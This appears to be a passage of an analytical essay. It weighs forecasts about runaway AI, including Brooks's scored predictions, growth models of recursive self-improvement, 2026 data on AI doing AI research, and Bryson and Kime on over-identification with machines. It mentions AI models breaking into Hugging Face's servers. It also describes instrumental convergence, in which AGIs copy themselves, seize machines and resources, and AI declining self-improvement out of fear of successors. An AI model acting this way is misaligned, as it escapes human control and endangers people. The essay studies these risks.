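Brooks argued that a successfully malevolent AI would need a direct understanding of the world, a deep understanding of people, and hands or other tools that could outdo human hands. He considered each of these much harder than landing a winged aircraft on a branch, which engineers had only recently managed after more than a century of powered flight. He also pointed to Cyc, a project in which Doug Lenat's team had spent twenty years writing down millions of facts about the everyday world. Researchers had found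 Cyc useful, but it hadn't given any machine even a simple understanding of that world. Brooks expected malevolent AI to take "most likely, centuries".

He ended with a study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions, made since 1950, about when human-level AI would arrive. Armstrong and Sotala found no difference between the predictions of experts and those of non-experts. They also found that people tended to place the date 15 to 25 years after the time of writing, whenever that was. If the forecasters had been closing in on a real date, the gap should have shrunk. Someone who correctly expected a machine in 1980 would have said "in 20 years" in 1960 and "in 5 years" in 1975. Instead the date kept moving away. Bostrom suggested a reason, which MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* reproduces: twenty years is near enough to get attention, but may be about as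 long as the forecaster's career has left to run. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI.)

Brooks took the study to show that "no one knows, they just guess". Sotala, who also co-wrote the survey of responses to AGI risk, objected in a comment. He found it curious that Brooks said this and then, in the next paragraph, confidently stated that human-level AI was too far off to worry about. Sotala thought the study supported the more modest conclusion that such AI might come soon or might take a long time, and that nobody should be too confident either way.

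Sotala is right about this. Someone who has no idea when human-level AI will arrive, and spreads her probability evenly over the next 300 years, still has to give it a 10 per cent chance of arriving in the first 30. That is far too much to dismiss as "an immense waste of time", as Brooks did. MIRI compares the case with flight. In 1850 a well-informed person could have pointed to a long series of failed flying machines and doubted that anyone would succeed within 60 years, but she would have had no good reason to say that success was centuries away. The Wright brothers flew in 1903. Predicting when a machine will arrive, or that it won't arrive for centuries, requires a good model of how to build it.

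In Brooks's defence, his examples of slow progress were evidence that some of the problems were hard. But he couldn't tell from them whether one new method might solve several problems together, which is to some extent what happened. In 2014 he wrote that deep learning did little to help a machine grasp that cats are more like dogs than like salamanders, and didn't help it explain how it knew something or say what would follow if that were false. Eight years later, ChatGPT could discuss all of this. Brooks can say that its answers only sound right, but when he wrote, he wasn't expecting machines to produce even those.

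Brooks's forecast about lizard-level intentionality has until 2044 to come true, and he never said how to measure a lizard's intentionality. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's servers overcame obstacles that no lizard could, but Brooks could accept this and still deny that the models intended anything.

By 2017 Brooks was making a weaker claim. In *Domo Arigato Mr. Roboto*, he wrote that "the next few decades" would bring no benevolent or malevolent AI with any internal understanding of those terms. He also believed that AI was in a bubble that would burst, or at least deflate, "before too long". More than eight years later, in his January 2026 scorecard, he described the craziest hype he had seen in fifty years in the field.

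### The dated predictions

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published several dozen predictions about cars, AI and space travel, and promised to review them every January until 2050, when he would be 95. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*, Brooks (2022) explains that he had seen hype lead people to fear, for example, that truck drivers were about to lose their jobs.

Brooks used three kinds of date. "NET 2028" means no earlier than 2028, "BY 2028" means by that year, and "NIML" means not in my lifetime, or not before 2050. To choose a date, he asked how far the technology had already come. If nobody had demonstrated it even in a laboratory, he assumed it was a very long way off. If only prototypes existed, it was still a long way off. If people were already using versions of it on a large scale and only gradual improvements remained, it might arrive fairly soon.

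The table lists some of Brooks's forecasts and the status of each, as he described it in his scorecards and in his July 2026 update, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*.

| Prediction | Date set in 2018 | Position by July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An agreed "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Language models, in 2023 |
| A conversational agent with long-term context that doesn't fall into repeated patterns | Demonstration NET 2023, in use 2025 | Half achieved; Brooks says he was too optimistic |
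| A driverless taxi that picks up and drops off anywhere in part of a major US city | NET 2032 | A service that looks like this since 2024, with remote human help |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | NET 2028 | Waymo plans to reach 10 in 2026 |
| A robot that gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | NET 2028 | No reliable demonstration of even one kind |
| A robot that carries a package from a vehicle into a house | Demonstration NET 2025, in use NET 2028 | No plausible demonstration |
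| A robot that can find its way around almost any US home | Demonstration NET 2026, expensive product NET 2030 | No demonstration |
| An AI system with an ongoing existence, at the level of a mouse | NET 2030 | Open |
| A robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | NET 2048 | Open |
| A robot that understands human existence as a six-year-old does | NIML | Open |

In January 2026 Brooks judged that his predictions had "held up pretty well", though he had been "a little too optimistic" overall. He compared them with 20 forecasts about self-driving cars that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen of these were due by the end of 2025, and by his reckoning none had come true. His own record is much better, but he scores it himself, and the way he framed his predictions makes a good score easier to get.

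A "no earlier than" prediction can fail only if something happens too soon. Of Brooks's 14 entries on robotics and AI, five set a latest date, and four of those concern what people would say or agree about AI. The fifth predicts dexterous robot hands by 2040, with the comment "I hope!". Brooks also gave 2025 as the date for general use of the conversational agent, and he marks that date as wrong. He treats the other dates sometimes as limits and sometimes as estimates. In July 2026 he wrote that he had been "way too optimistic" about robots for the elderly and also that he had been right. Both statements are true, because he had predicted only that such robots would not arrive before 2028.

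Brooks is proudest of his forecast of the "next big thing", with some reason. He said it would arrive between 2023 and 2027, and that people would already have published papers about it. *Attention Is All You Need*, the key paper behind language models, had come out in June 2017. He admits that he had no idea it would be language models and that he was lucky with the date. However, he had predicted something beyond deep learning, and language models are deep learning on a larger scale. Yann LeCun, a leading researcher in the field, commented on the original post that deep learning would not go away. He compared it to the general idea of a heat engine rather than to the steam engine, which was only one kind. Brooks replied that he had meant only that the hype would move on to something else. It did, but to a product of deep learning, as LeCun's comparison suggested.

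The driverless taxi forecast is harder to score. Waymo was running something that looked like the predicted service in San Francisco eight years before the date Brooks had set. He calls this "hemming and hawing", his label for cases where a company seems to have delivered what it promised but people are helping behind the scenes. Remote staff tell the cars what to do when they get stuck, and gig workers earn about $20 for jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open. Brooks had good reason to be wary of such claims. In Econlib's 2018 interview *Rodney Brooks on Artificial Intelligence*, he describes a "driverless" taxi in Tokyo that made four round trips a day on a single route, with a person in the driver's seat. Waymo's service is far more than that. Brooks's forecast was eight years too late for when a passenger could hail a car with nobody in it, but these cars still need people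 to help them.

Brooks has also underestimated how fast a new technology can spread. SpaceX had launched its Falcon 9 rocket 46 times when he made his predictions. By the start of 2026 the total was 582, a growth rate of 38 per cent a year for eight years, which Brooks says he did not foresee. His forecast for electric cars has held so far. He predicted that they would not reach 30 per cent of US sales before 2027, which annoyed people who thought him far too pessimistic, and in 2025 their share was less than 8.5 per cent.

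Brooks's most important claim about the runaway scenario appears in the text below his 2018 AI predictions rather than in the tables, so he has never had to score it. He wrote that no general intelligence would suddenly be able to do all sorts of things that people can do, and that there would be only "point solutions for a long, long time to come". He put progress towards human-level intelligence and physical ability at less than 1 per cent, though he admitted that he had made the number up. Five years later, people were using a single language model to write essays, translate, explain jokes and produce computer code. It couldn't do physical tasks such as opening a door, and it made things up, but "point solution" is a poor description of it, so this looks like his most important forecasting error.

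### After January 2026

In his July update, Brooks scored seven predictions for 2026 to 2028 early because he thought their outcomes were already clear. Seven of his robotics and AI predictions remain open, and the earliest date is 2030. He also relaxed his definition of a driverless taxi to include cars with remote human help, though not those with a safety driver in a front seat. Even so, he doesn't believe Waymo can expand from 10 cities to 50 in 2027.

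Brooks is now also tracking five forecasts for the decade to 2036, which he first posted in March 2025. Two of them bear on AI's dangers. He expects the dexterity of robots in use to remain "pathetic" compared with that of human hands, and he expects developers to surround language models with "lots of mechanism to keep them boxed in". He says that for most uses nobody has invented those mechanisms yet. He is thinking mainly about false or annoying answers, but the forecast is notable because he had earlier dismissed the need for precautions against powerful AI.

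*Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (Brooks, 2026), published in August, expands on the seventh of the errors he lists. Brooks argues that new research ideas take 10 to 20 years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, that software usually takes 20 years or more to spread widely, and that reshaping an economy takes over 50 years. He says that hype moves much faster than any of these, and that people who confuse the speeds make bad predictions. When a reader asked whether the cycles were getting shorter, especially with generative AI, Brooks replied that the reader was making the "this time is different" mistake and believed it because he wanted to live at a special time. This is a weak answer, because the reader had asked about a trend and Brooks could have given examples of recent technologies that spread no faster than older ones.

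The essay also leaves a gap that matters for premise 2. Brooks accepts that once a technology works in the laboratory, a "gold rush" can bring major improvements every six months or so. A company that used AI to design better AI would work at that speed, and it wouldn't have to wait for hospitals and insurance firms to change their practices.

### Other forecasts and measurements

Brooks's record divides fairly neatly into what machines do with bodies and what they do with words and code, and other people's measurements divide in the same way. Robots still fail at most household tasks, even in simulation. Robohub reported in November 2026 that the new AI100 report lists embodied AI, meaning AI that acts through a body, among the field's open grand challenges. Language models, by contrast, are improving rapidly, and METR found that this includes the abilities relevant to AI research.

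Other sceptics have also forecast well over short periods. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of AI companies' claims, counts 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, though like Brooks he scores his own predictions. He predicts no AGI in 2026 or 2027, and expects humanoid robots for the home to be "all demo and very little product", citing Brooks on how hard real homes are. But someone could correctly predict that AGI won't arrive within two years without knowing whether it will take 10 years or 200.

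Few experts have expected it to take centuries. In a 2013 survey that MIRI cites, the most frequently cited authors in AI estimated when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Their median answers put a 10 per cent chance on 2024, a 50 per cent chance on 2050 and a 90 per cent chance on 2070, assuming that scientific progress continued without interruption. The survey is old, and Armstrong and Sotala's study is a reason not to trust such answers very far. Bostrom thought a 10 per cent chance of no such machine by 2075, or even by 2100, was too low. Although he worried about superintelligence, he was less confident than the experts that the machines leading to it would come soon. Brooks was more confident about the date than any of them, although he had cited a study showing that nobody could predict it.

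## Whether machines that improve themselves would run away

Brooks's forecasts have been least accurate about software, which a machine improving itself would mostly be working on. Premise 2 is that machines will improve their successors faster than people can follow. To consider it on its own, suppose that someone has built a machine that does AI research as well as people do. Its first improvement to itself makes it a better researcher. The second might then come sooner and do more, or good ideas might run out faster than the machine gains ability.

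### A growth model

Many writers on the subject use some version of this equation:

dI/dt = c·I^p

Here, I is the machine's ability and t is time in years, so the left-hand side is the speed at which ability grows. The constant c sets the pace at the start. The exponent p determines how much a gain in ability speeds up further gains. When ability doubles, the speed of improvement rises by a factor of about 1.4 if p = 0.5, 2 if p = 1, and about 2.8 if p = 1.5.

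Suppose ability starts at 1 and c is 0.5 a year. All three machines in the table then initially improve at 50 per cent a year.

| Time | Ability if p = 0.5 | Ability if p = 1 | Ability if p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 2 years | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 3 years | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 3.9 years | 3.9 | 7.0 | 1,600 |
| 4 years | 4 | 7.4 | unbounded |

The formulas behind the columns are (1 + t/4)², e^(t/2) and 1/(1 − t/4)². In the last, the denominator reaches zero at four years, so ability passes every finite level before then. The machine with p = 0.5 never stops improving, but its growth rate halves to 25 per cent a year by the end of the fourth year.

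So the dispute over premise 2 is largely about p, which is hard to observe. After one year the three machines differ by less than 15 per cent, and nobody can measure machine ability that precisely. Growth in the model is also slower when p is just above the threshold. With p = 1.1, ability is about 9.3 times its starting level after four years and doesn't become infinite until year 20.

The philosopher Toby Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects infinite ability. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) takes a model's prediction of infinite ability by a certain date as a sign that something missing from the model must come to dominate before then. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, gives the example of a famous 1960 model that predicted an infinite human population by 2026. Population growth slowed, and the United Nations has since projected that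 the population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Ord replies to such examples that a curve that fits well for only a short time can still cover a huge range of abilities before it fails.

### What determines the exponent

Recent models get p from a theory of economic growth by Charles Jones. In that theory, two things hold researchers back. They get in each other's way, so twice as many people produce less than twice as much. They also use up the easy ideas first. Ord writes the theory as

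dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

where A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each of them is. The number λ is at most 1, and it is lower the more the researchers duplicate each other's work. The number β is higher the faster ideas become harder to find.

With a fixed number of human researchers, growth in this model is slower than exponential. If the researchers are instead programs, and A measures how efficiently AI software uses computers, a company with a fixed stock of computers can run twice as many AI researchers each time A doubles. The number of researchers, L, then grows in proportion to A, and the exponent on A, p, becomes 1 + λ − β. For example, if λ is 0.6, a β of 0.4 gives a p of 1.2, and a β of 0.8 gives a p of 0.8.

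A sceptic who shows that ideas are getting harder to find has shown that β is above zero, but p stays below 1 only if β is larger than λ.

Ord points out that this is a model of cheaper AI labour, which may not be the same as more intelligent AI. Modellers prefer to use efficiency because nobody agrees on a scale for intelligence, and the choice of scale can change p. Chess ratings, for example, are logarithmic, so a program that gains the same number of rating points every year also multiplies its odds of beating a fixed opponent by the same factor every year. Its progress is linear when measured in rating points and exponential when measured in odds.

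### Reasons to expect low returns

Brooks used the iPod to illustrate one of his seven errors, assuming that exponential growth will continue. The iPod's storage doubled repeatedly until it reached 160 gigabytes in 2007. Ten more annual doublings would have brought it to over 160,000 gigabytes in 2017, but phones then had a few hundred, because hardly anyone wanted to carry more music than that. That limit seems unlikely to apply to AI research, since a company with an AI that does research well has good reason to want one that does it better.

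Nordmann (2008), in *Singular Simplicity*, made a similar complaint with a better example. In 2002 people could send 2 bits a minute to a computer through a brain interface, and by 2006 they could send 40. Enthusiasts concluded that the interface would be as fast as speech by 2020. They ignored the great concentration a person needs to send each bit, which faster electronics do not reduce. Nordmann, a philosopher of science, also noted that Moore's Law, the regular doubling of computing power, lasted partly because chip makers adopted it as a plan and spent vast sums to meet it. But one of his readers objected that a history of accelerating technology is only supporting evidence for an intelligence explosion. The argument depends on the feedback, which could start even if earlier progress had been slow.

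Jeff Hawkins, who founded the handheld computer company Palm and later worked on computer memory modelled on the brain, did address the feedback from self-improvement. In a short statement for the 2008 magazine issue that included the essays by Zorpette and Horgan, he said that runaway growth in intelligence would never happen. He argued that intelligence depends largely on experience and training, so a machine with a better design would still have a lot to learn. He added that exponential growth consumes matter, energy and time exponentially, and that these always run short eventually. He nevertheless expected people to build machines more intelligent than themselves, possibly quickly.

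His point about experience is stronger than the one about resources, because some experience can't be hurried. An AI system doing AI research has to train something with a new method and wait to find out whether the method works. However, programs can share what they learn in a way that people can't, and a company can copy a trained model without training it again. The point about resources shows that growth must end, but not whether it will end just above the human level or far beyond it. Until then, better software gets more out of the same computers.

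François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, developed the argument from experience in his essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). He argued that a brain achieves little without a body, an environment and the knowledge that a civilisation has built up. He added that no person has ever designed a mind cleverer than their own, and that if anything does, it will be civilisation as a whole, over a long time. He also considered science an existing example of a system that improves itself. Science produces instruments and computers that make scientists more productive, and the number of scientists has grown enormously, but in his judgement it advances at a roughly steady pace because the remaining problems are harder and researchers find it harder to keep up with each other.

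This is the sceptics' best historical comparison. Its weakness is the claim that progress has been "steady", because the pace of science depends on what one counts, as with chess ratings. The comparison is also limited because AI systems could be copied, which has never been possible with the best researchers.

Thorstad makes the most careful case for low returns. He grants that machines may approach human intelligence, and questions only whether they would then improve as fast as the argument requires. He thinks such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and gives four further reasons to doubt it.

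Thorstad first argues that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States, and by the 2000s it produced less than one. The research productivity of the semiconductor industry fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, and Moore's Law continued only because companies spent so much more on research. Thorstad adds that machines doing research would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problem rather than the researcher.

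The eighteen-fold rise in semiconductor research effort was spread over about 21 doublings of chip capacity, at one every two years, so each doubling took only about 15 per cent more research than the one before. If AI researchers had been designing those chips, and each doubling had let the industry run twice as many of them, the number of researchers would easily have grown faster than the amount of research needed. A large fall in research productivity is therefore compatible with a runaway, though this example doesn't show that p would have been above 1, because the industry would also have needed new factories.

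Thorstad's next reason, that bottlenecks limit progress, is stronger. If a machine can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the last tenth, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. AI research includes ordering chips, building power stations and waiting for experiments, and any of these could be the tenth that can't be sped up. He makes a similar argument about physical constraints, since the best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom and chips overheat if engineers push too much energy through them.

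Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cites a study of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, in which computing power grew exponentially and performance grew at best linearly. He also notes that the number of transistors on a leading chip rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, and that few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Ord's point about ratings weakens the evidence from the study, since two of its five measures are logarithmic. The transistor comparison is a fair challenge to anyone who treats hardware growth as growth in intelligence.

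### Chalmers and Bostrom on high returns

The philosopher David Chalmers gave the best-known argument for high returns in 2010. His central claim, which Thorstad quotes, is that the ability to design intelligent machines rises in proportion to intelligence. A machine 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer would then produce a successor at least 10 per cent more intelligent than itself. Growth would be exponential (p = 1) if every round took the same time, and faster if the rounds became shorter.

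Chalmers supported this by comparing Turing with an average person. He called the difference in their design abilities relatively small, but Turing could design a computer and the average person could design nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy ideas were still available, so it can't show that returns stay high through many rounds of improvement. He also thinks that Chalmers confuses intelligence with the ability to design machines. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to do what he did. Both replies are right, and the example shows at most that returns were once high.

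Bostrom modelled the rate at which a system's intelligence increases as the effort put into improving it divided by its resistance to improvement. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and resistance stays constant, the rate is proportional to intelligence. Bostrom also considered the case in which resistance falls as intelligence rises, which makes the rate proportional to the square of intelligence once the machine does most of the work on itself. In his example of this case, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting value after 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months.

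To justify falling resistance, Bostrom supposed that systems had been doubling in capacity every 18 months under roughly constant effort, which he thought roughly matched the history of hardware and software. But according to Thorstad's semiconductor figure, effort had risen eighteen-fold. Without the assumption of constant effort, Bostrom's case for p = 2 has very little evidence.

### Automated AI research

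Since 2025 the case for high returns has relied more on data about machine learning. Eth and Davidson (2025) argued that AI systems able to automate AI research might cause a software intelligence explosion, even without more computers. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, tried to estimate its size.

They imagine a company that replaces each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. The company's stock of computers stays the same. Better software gives it more AI labour, which produces better software. Davidson and Houlden then estimate three quantities:

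- Software progress becomes 2 to 32 times as fast when the company first deploys the system, with a median of 8.
- The returns to research, which they call r, lie between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. Progress accelerates after the first jump only if r is above 1.
- Software can become between a million and ten million billion times as efficient before it reaches its limits.

They run the model many times with values drawn from these ranges. In about 60 per cent of the runs, at least three years of progress at the recent pace fit into one year, and in about 20 per cent at least ten do. They think 30 years of progress in one year is unlikely without a major change in how AI works.

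Their r is a ratio and p is an exponent, but both have a threshold of 1. In the growth model, the median r of 1.2 corresponds to a p of at most about 1.17. Each doubling of software efficiency would then take at most 11 per cent less time than the one before. This p is far below Bostrom's value of 2, and a modest error in the estimates would put it below 1.

These results depend heavily on the first jump in the speed of software progress. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to more computing power. A year of software progress at eight times the recent speed therefore equals about four years of overall progress, even if it never accelerates again. If the estimate of the jump is about right, even someone who completely rejects the intelligence explosion would have to accept this burst.

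Davidson and Houlden say that guesswork and subjective judgement strongly influence their numbers. Their most important assumption is that more AI researchers can always make up for a shortage of computing power, though less and less efficiently. If they can't, because new ideas are worthless until tested in large experiments, then computing power becomes the bottleneck, like the last tenth in Thorstad's argument, and the acceleration soon stops. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* identifies the same two limits, new ideas getting harder to find and a dependence on computing power, and reports that experts disagree wildly about whether they would stop the acceleration.

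A company could test this now by giving one research team a tenth of the usual computing power and comparing its rate of discovery with that of a normal team. If the first team's rate is close to a tenth of the normal team's, extra AI researchers won't help much.

Another disagreement, about λ, is whether a copied AI researcher counts as an extra one. *Rebooting the Singularity*, a reply to sceptics such as Thorstad that Davidson co-wrote, assumes that it roughly does. A commenter objected that identical copies share the same blind spots, and that science depends on people who disagree. One of the paper's authors replied that a company that keeps hiring has to settle for weaker candidates, while copies of a talented researcher would all be as good as the first and could retrain and specialise. The commenter accepted this for a few copies but thought that a company made up entirely of copies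 of one person would suffer from groupthink. He also found a misplaced decimal point in one of the paper's ranges for r. The corrected range runs from 0.82 to 2.42, so it includes values both below and above 1.

### Improvement in steps

All these models treat improvement as continuous, which leaves out another limit on its speed. A machine has to design its successor, train it and put it to work before the successor can contribute. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, and proves that ability can't become infinite in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. If every cycle takes at least a week, for example, at most 52 can happen in a year, and each adds a finite amount.

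The effect is large even in the earlier example. If the machine with p = 1.5 can apply its improvements only once a year, its ability rises from 1 to 1.5, then to 2.4, 4.3 and, after four years, 8.8, whereas the continuous model had it reaching infinity by then. Yearly steps delay the explosion but don't prevent it. By the eighth year the machine's ability is about 4,000, and by then each step multiplies it by more than ten.

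The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described in 1985 how each cycle of improvement might be shorter than the last. If AI researchers run on the chips they design, the researchers double in speed each time the chips do. The first doubling takes two years, the next one year, the next six months, and the total never exceeds four years. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that the length of a cycle can fall anywhere near zero. If there is a fast explosion, he expects it to accelerate only until the cycle can't get any shorter.

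### Evidence from 2026

AI now does a great deal of work inside the companies that build it. Anthropic says in *When AI Builds Itself* (2026) that its Claude models wrote more than 80 per cent of the code it added to its own software in May 2026. In a September post about measuring the pace of AI development, the company says Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervise this work.

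The share of code is Anthropic's own count, and a line of code may be trivial or important. The share of work that Claude leads is a rating that depends on someone's judgement of what leading means, and Anthropic says it used its own models to make the ratings. The rise from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months is probably too large to be an artefact of the method, but the exact figures deserve little weight until outsiders have checked them.

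Neither figure measures acceleration, and Anthropic reports that it has found no sustained twofold speed-up. Thorstad's arithmetic about bottlenecks helps to explain how the figures are compatible with that finding. If the work that Claude leads had taken up 26 per cent of the company's research time, and Claude now did it instantly, research overall would go only about 1.35 times as fast. A test for a twofold speed-up wouldn't detect this. It would also provide very little evidence about p, because early growth looks much the same whatever p is.

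Kinniment and colleagues gathered their evidence of rapid improvement for METR, outside the AI companies, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement AI itself has caused. More computing power, staff and money could produce the same trend.

Two papers from September 2026 try to separate these causes. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham and others complain that people use the phrase "recursive self-improvement" inconsistently. On the loosest definition, it covers almost any technology that has contributed to its own improvement. They instead define "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI systems are enough to speed up AI progress without any growth in human labour, computing power for training or other outside inputs. Full automation of research doesn't guarantee this, because the difficulty of finding new ideas could grow faster than the automated researchers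 improve.

METR's *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) says that the most uncertain part of self-improvement is how much a more capable model speeds up the discovery of better algorithms. It lists several reasons why an acceleration might fizzle out, including shortages of data and computing power and the possibility that models become better at research without becoming better at anything else. It doesn't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, so it can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. It calls its own estimates "very loose" and asks AI companies to publish more data.

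*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adapts the reproduction number from epidemiology to compare the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress becomes harder. When the number is above 1, the effect of a small improvement grows from one development cycle to the next, and below 1 it fades. The paper finds that a system can pass 1 before anyone sees an acceleration, and that progress can be rapid while the number stays below 1. A company could therefore honestly report nothing unusual after a runaway had begun, and an outsider could mistake rapid progress driven by heavy spending for a runaway.

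AI is speeding up AI research by some amount, but on the evidence so far, p could be above or below 1, and nobody has good grounds for saying, as Hawkins did, that a runaway will never happen. The sceptics have a much stronger case against an explosion within days, because Bostrom misread the history when he argued for a very high p, and because real development cycles take time.

### Growth that people could not control

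People can lose control even when p is low, if c is high enough. If p is 0.5 and c is 5 instead of 0.5, ability reaches about 12 times its starting level after one year, even though its percentage growth rate falls the whole time. Ability takes a century to run away if p is 1.5 but c is only 0.02, which gives people most of that century to prepare.

The most useful comparison is between the pace of improvement and the time people need to find and correct a fault. Suppose a company takes six months to study a new system thoroughly. At the recent pace, its newest system is half a year of progress ahead of the one it has just finished studying. After the median first jump in Davidson and Houlden's model, the newest system is two years of progress ahead. For comparison, GPT-2 and the first version of ChatGPT were three years apart. This burst could happen with p below 1 and then fade, leaving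 people with systems they never had time to understand.

Growth in large, infrequent steps has a different danger. If machines arrive one generation at a time, as Brooks expected in 2008, people can learn from each before they build the next. But in the example with yearly steps, the eighth machine is more than ten times as able as the seventh, so experience with the seventh may be a poor guide. Ord fears self-improvement partly because bigger jumps take away the chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do. He also worries that progress would accelerate faster than safety research, and that one AI with the wrong aims could corrupt all its successors.

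Slower growth gives people more time, but not necessarily enough. Thorstad argues that anyone who predicts catastrophe without an explosion has more to prove. They have to explain how one system could dominate when its rivals have had time to catch up, how it could destroy humanity without extraordinary powers, and why people should act now instead of leaving the problem to a better-informed generation. These demands are reasonable, though the last is weaker if the burst might come within a few years. *Rebooting the Singularity* distinguishes strong and weak versions of the singularity hypothesis, and argues that the weak one is nearly as worrying for safety and much easier to defend.

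Machines might also decline to improve themselves. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that self-improvement is much less likely than most accounts of the danger assume, because an AI would have the same reason to fear a more capable successor as people do. That fear might restrain a machine acting on its own, but it offers less protection when a company has told the machine to do AI research and can replace it with one that will comply. Salib also accepts that people might build dangerous superintelligent systems without help from AI.

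## Bryson and Kime: why machines seem to be moral agents

Salib's machine declines to improve itself because it fears its successor. Bryson and Kime would ask why anyone expects a machine to fear or want anything. Their answer is in *Just an Artifact*, a six-page paper they published at an AI conference in Barcelona in July 2011. Much of the paper is about how people decide whom to care about, and little of it is about how AI works.

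### From social cohesion to over-identification

The argument runs roughly as follows:

- Ethics helps to hold a society together.
- It works largely through the obligations that people feel towards those they identify with.
- People define themselves by language, mathematics and reason, because these set them apart from other animals.
- Some machines now use language or reason, so people identify with them as well.
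- This misplaced identification gives people exaggerated fears of machines, exaggerated hopes for them, and a confused idea of what they owe them.

Bryson and Kime treat ethics as something that evolved. Murder destroys a society, so nearly every society forbids it, while other rules may be accidents of history. If fear of punishment were all that prevented crime, a good percentage of the population would have to join the police, and someone would have to keep the police in order too. A society therefore depends on most people behaving well because they feel they should.

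People feel obligation most strongly towards themselves and their families, and then towards neighbours and others with whom they have something in common. Bryson and Kime trace the feeling to infancy, when a child can't yet clearly distinguish itself from parents who want the same things for it as it does. Parents may also see the child as a continuation of their own lives. If people come to think of friends, the state and religion by analogy with family, helping them can feel like helping oneself. Bryson and Kime are describing how obligation works in a person's mind, and they leave open why it evolved.

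Other animals are the creatures most like people, and Bryson and Kime suggest that people protect their sense of being special by stressing whatever animals lack. As a result, people undervalue emotion and bodily experience, and misread each other's impulsive behaviour as reasoned. They are also badly prepared for a machine that talks or calculates, because it has the abilities they use to define themselves.

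Bryson and Kime call the result over-identification. They warn that people may take the machine for a participant in their society, and so misjudge what it can do. People may also value it too highly when they weigh it against their obligations to other people. In related earlier work, Bryson (2010) asked which metaphor for robot companions is accurate, and which is appropriate for the people who build and sell them.

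Bryson and Kime make both a technical and an ethical claim when they say that people over-identify with machines. The technical claim is that the public credits machines with far more ability than they have, and the ethical claim is that people value machines more than they should. Bryson and Kime admit that some of their readers may value the culture stored in programs as highly as some human lives, and they don't try to change those readers' minds. The technical claim was easier to defend in 2011 than it is now. According to the AI100 panel, few people in 2021 predicted where AI would be five years later, so at least some of the recent errors were underestimates.

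In this argument, identification makes people care about a machine and also leads them to assume that it has motives like their own. Either can happen without the other. A chess player may be sure that her opponent wants to beat her without caring about him, and a man may be fond of his old car without thinking that it wants anything. The fear that machines will conquer the world requires only the assumption about motives, so the theory of ethics and family feeling does little to explain it. *Challenges for an Ontology of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) takes up the term "overidentification" but keeps only this second effect, in which people see a machine do well at logic and language and ascribe further human attributes to it.

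Bryson and Kime could reply that caring about a machine and guessing at its motives both begin with seeing a likeness between it and ourselves. They also note that ethics can make people violent towards anyone who threatens their society. Someone who sees a machine as a member of society could then come to see it as a rival or a traitor, though nobody sees a car that way.

### The chess program, Tierra and the worm

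Bryson and Kime use Deep Blue as a counterexample to the assumption that any intelligent system wants power. Deep Blue won at chess without representing power. In 1998 they made the same point with a pocket calculator, which does arithmetic that its owner can't do unaided and plainly wants nothing. They argued that one aspect of cognition doesn't automatically bring the others, because the human combination of them came from millions of years of evolution.

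These examples disprove the idea that intelligence always brings a desire for power, but they are weaker evidence about what a machine would do with a wider choice of actions. Deep Blue could choose only chess moves, but it still had reason to guard its queen and take its opponent's pieces, since the player with more pieces usually wins. Bryson and Kime allow one exception, the values Deep Blue gave to pieces and positions, and this is therefore a small example of gathering resources for the sake of another goal. In their defence, people had built Deep Blue to value its pieces, and a program that values a queen has no reason to value anything outside the board. But the example can't show what a program would do if it could also rent more processors to search more deeply.

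Tom Ray designed the artificial-life system Tierra so that its programs compete for computing resources. The programs behave as if they wanted those resources, although hardly anyone would say that they do. Bryson and Kime use Tierra to distinguish behaviour from desire. They also point out that a stated desire is easy to fake, because anyone can make a computer print "I want to rule the world!!!" Since Ray intended the competition, however, Tierra is also an example of someone deliberately building a system that seeks resources.

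Bryson and Kime's comparison of the 1988 Internet worm to a bomb is slightly misleading, because people who drop a bomb on a city intend to destroy it, whereas nobody intended what happened in 1988. Bryson and Kime acknowledge in the 2011 version that such things can happen without intent by either the programmer or the program.

The worm example offers little reassurance about runaway AI. Sotala and Yampolskiy expect that AGIs which follow rational economic theory will tend to copy themselves, break into other machines and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. This tendency, called instrumental convergence, doesn't depend on the machines having feelings. Bryson and Kime are right that the worm wanted nothing, but it spread in much this way and disabled computers around the world.

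### Hopes for machines and duties towards them

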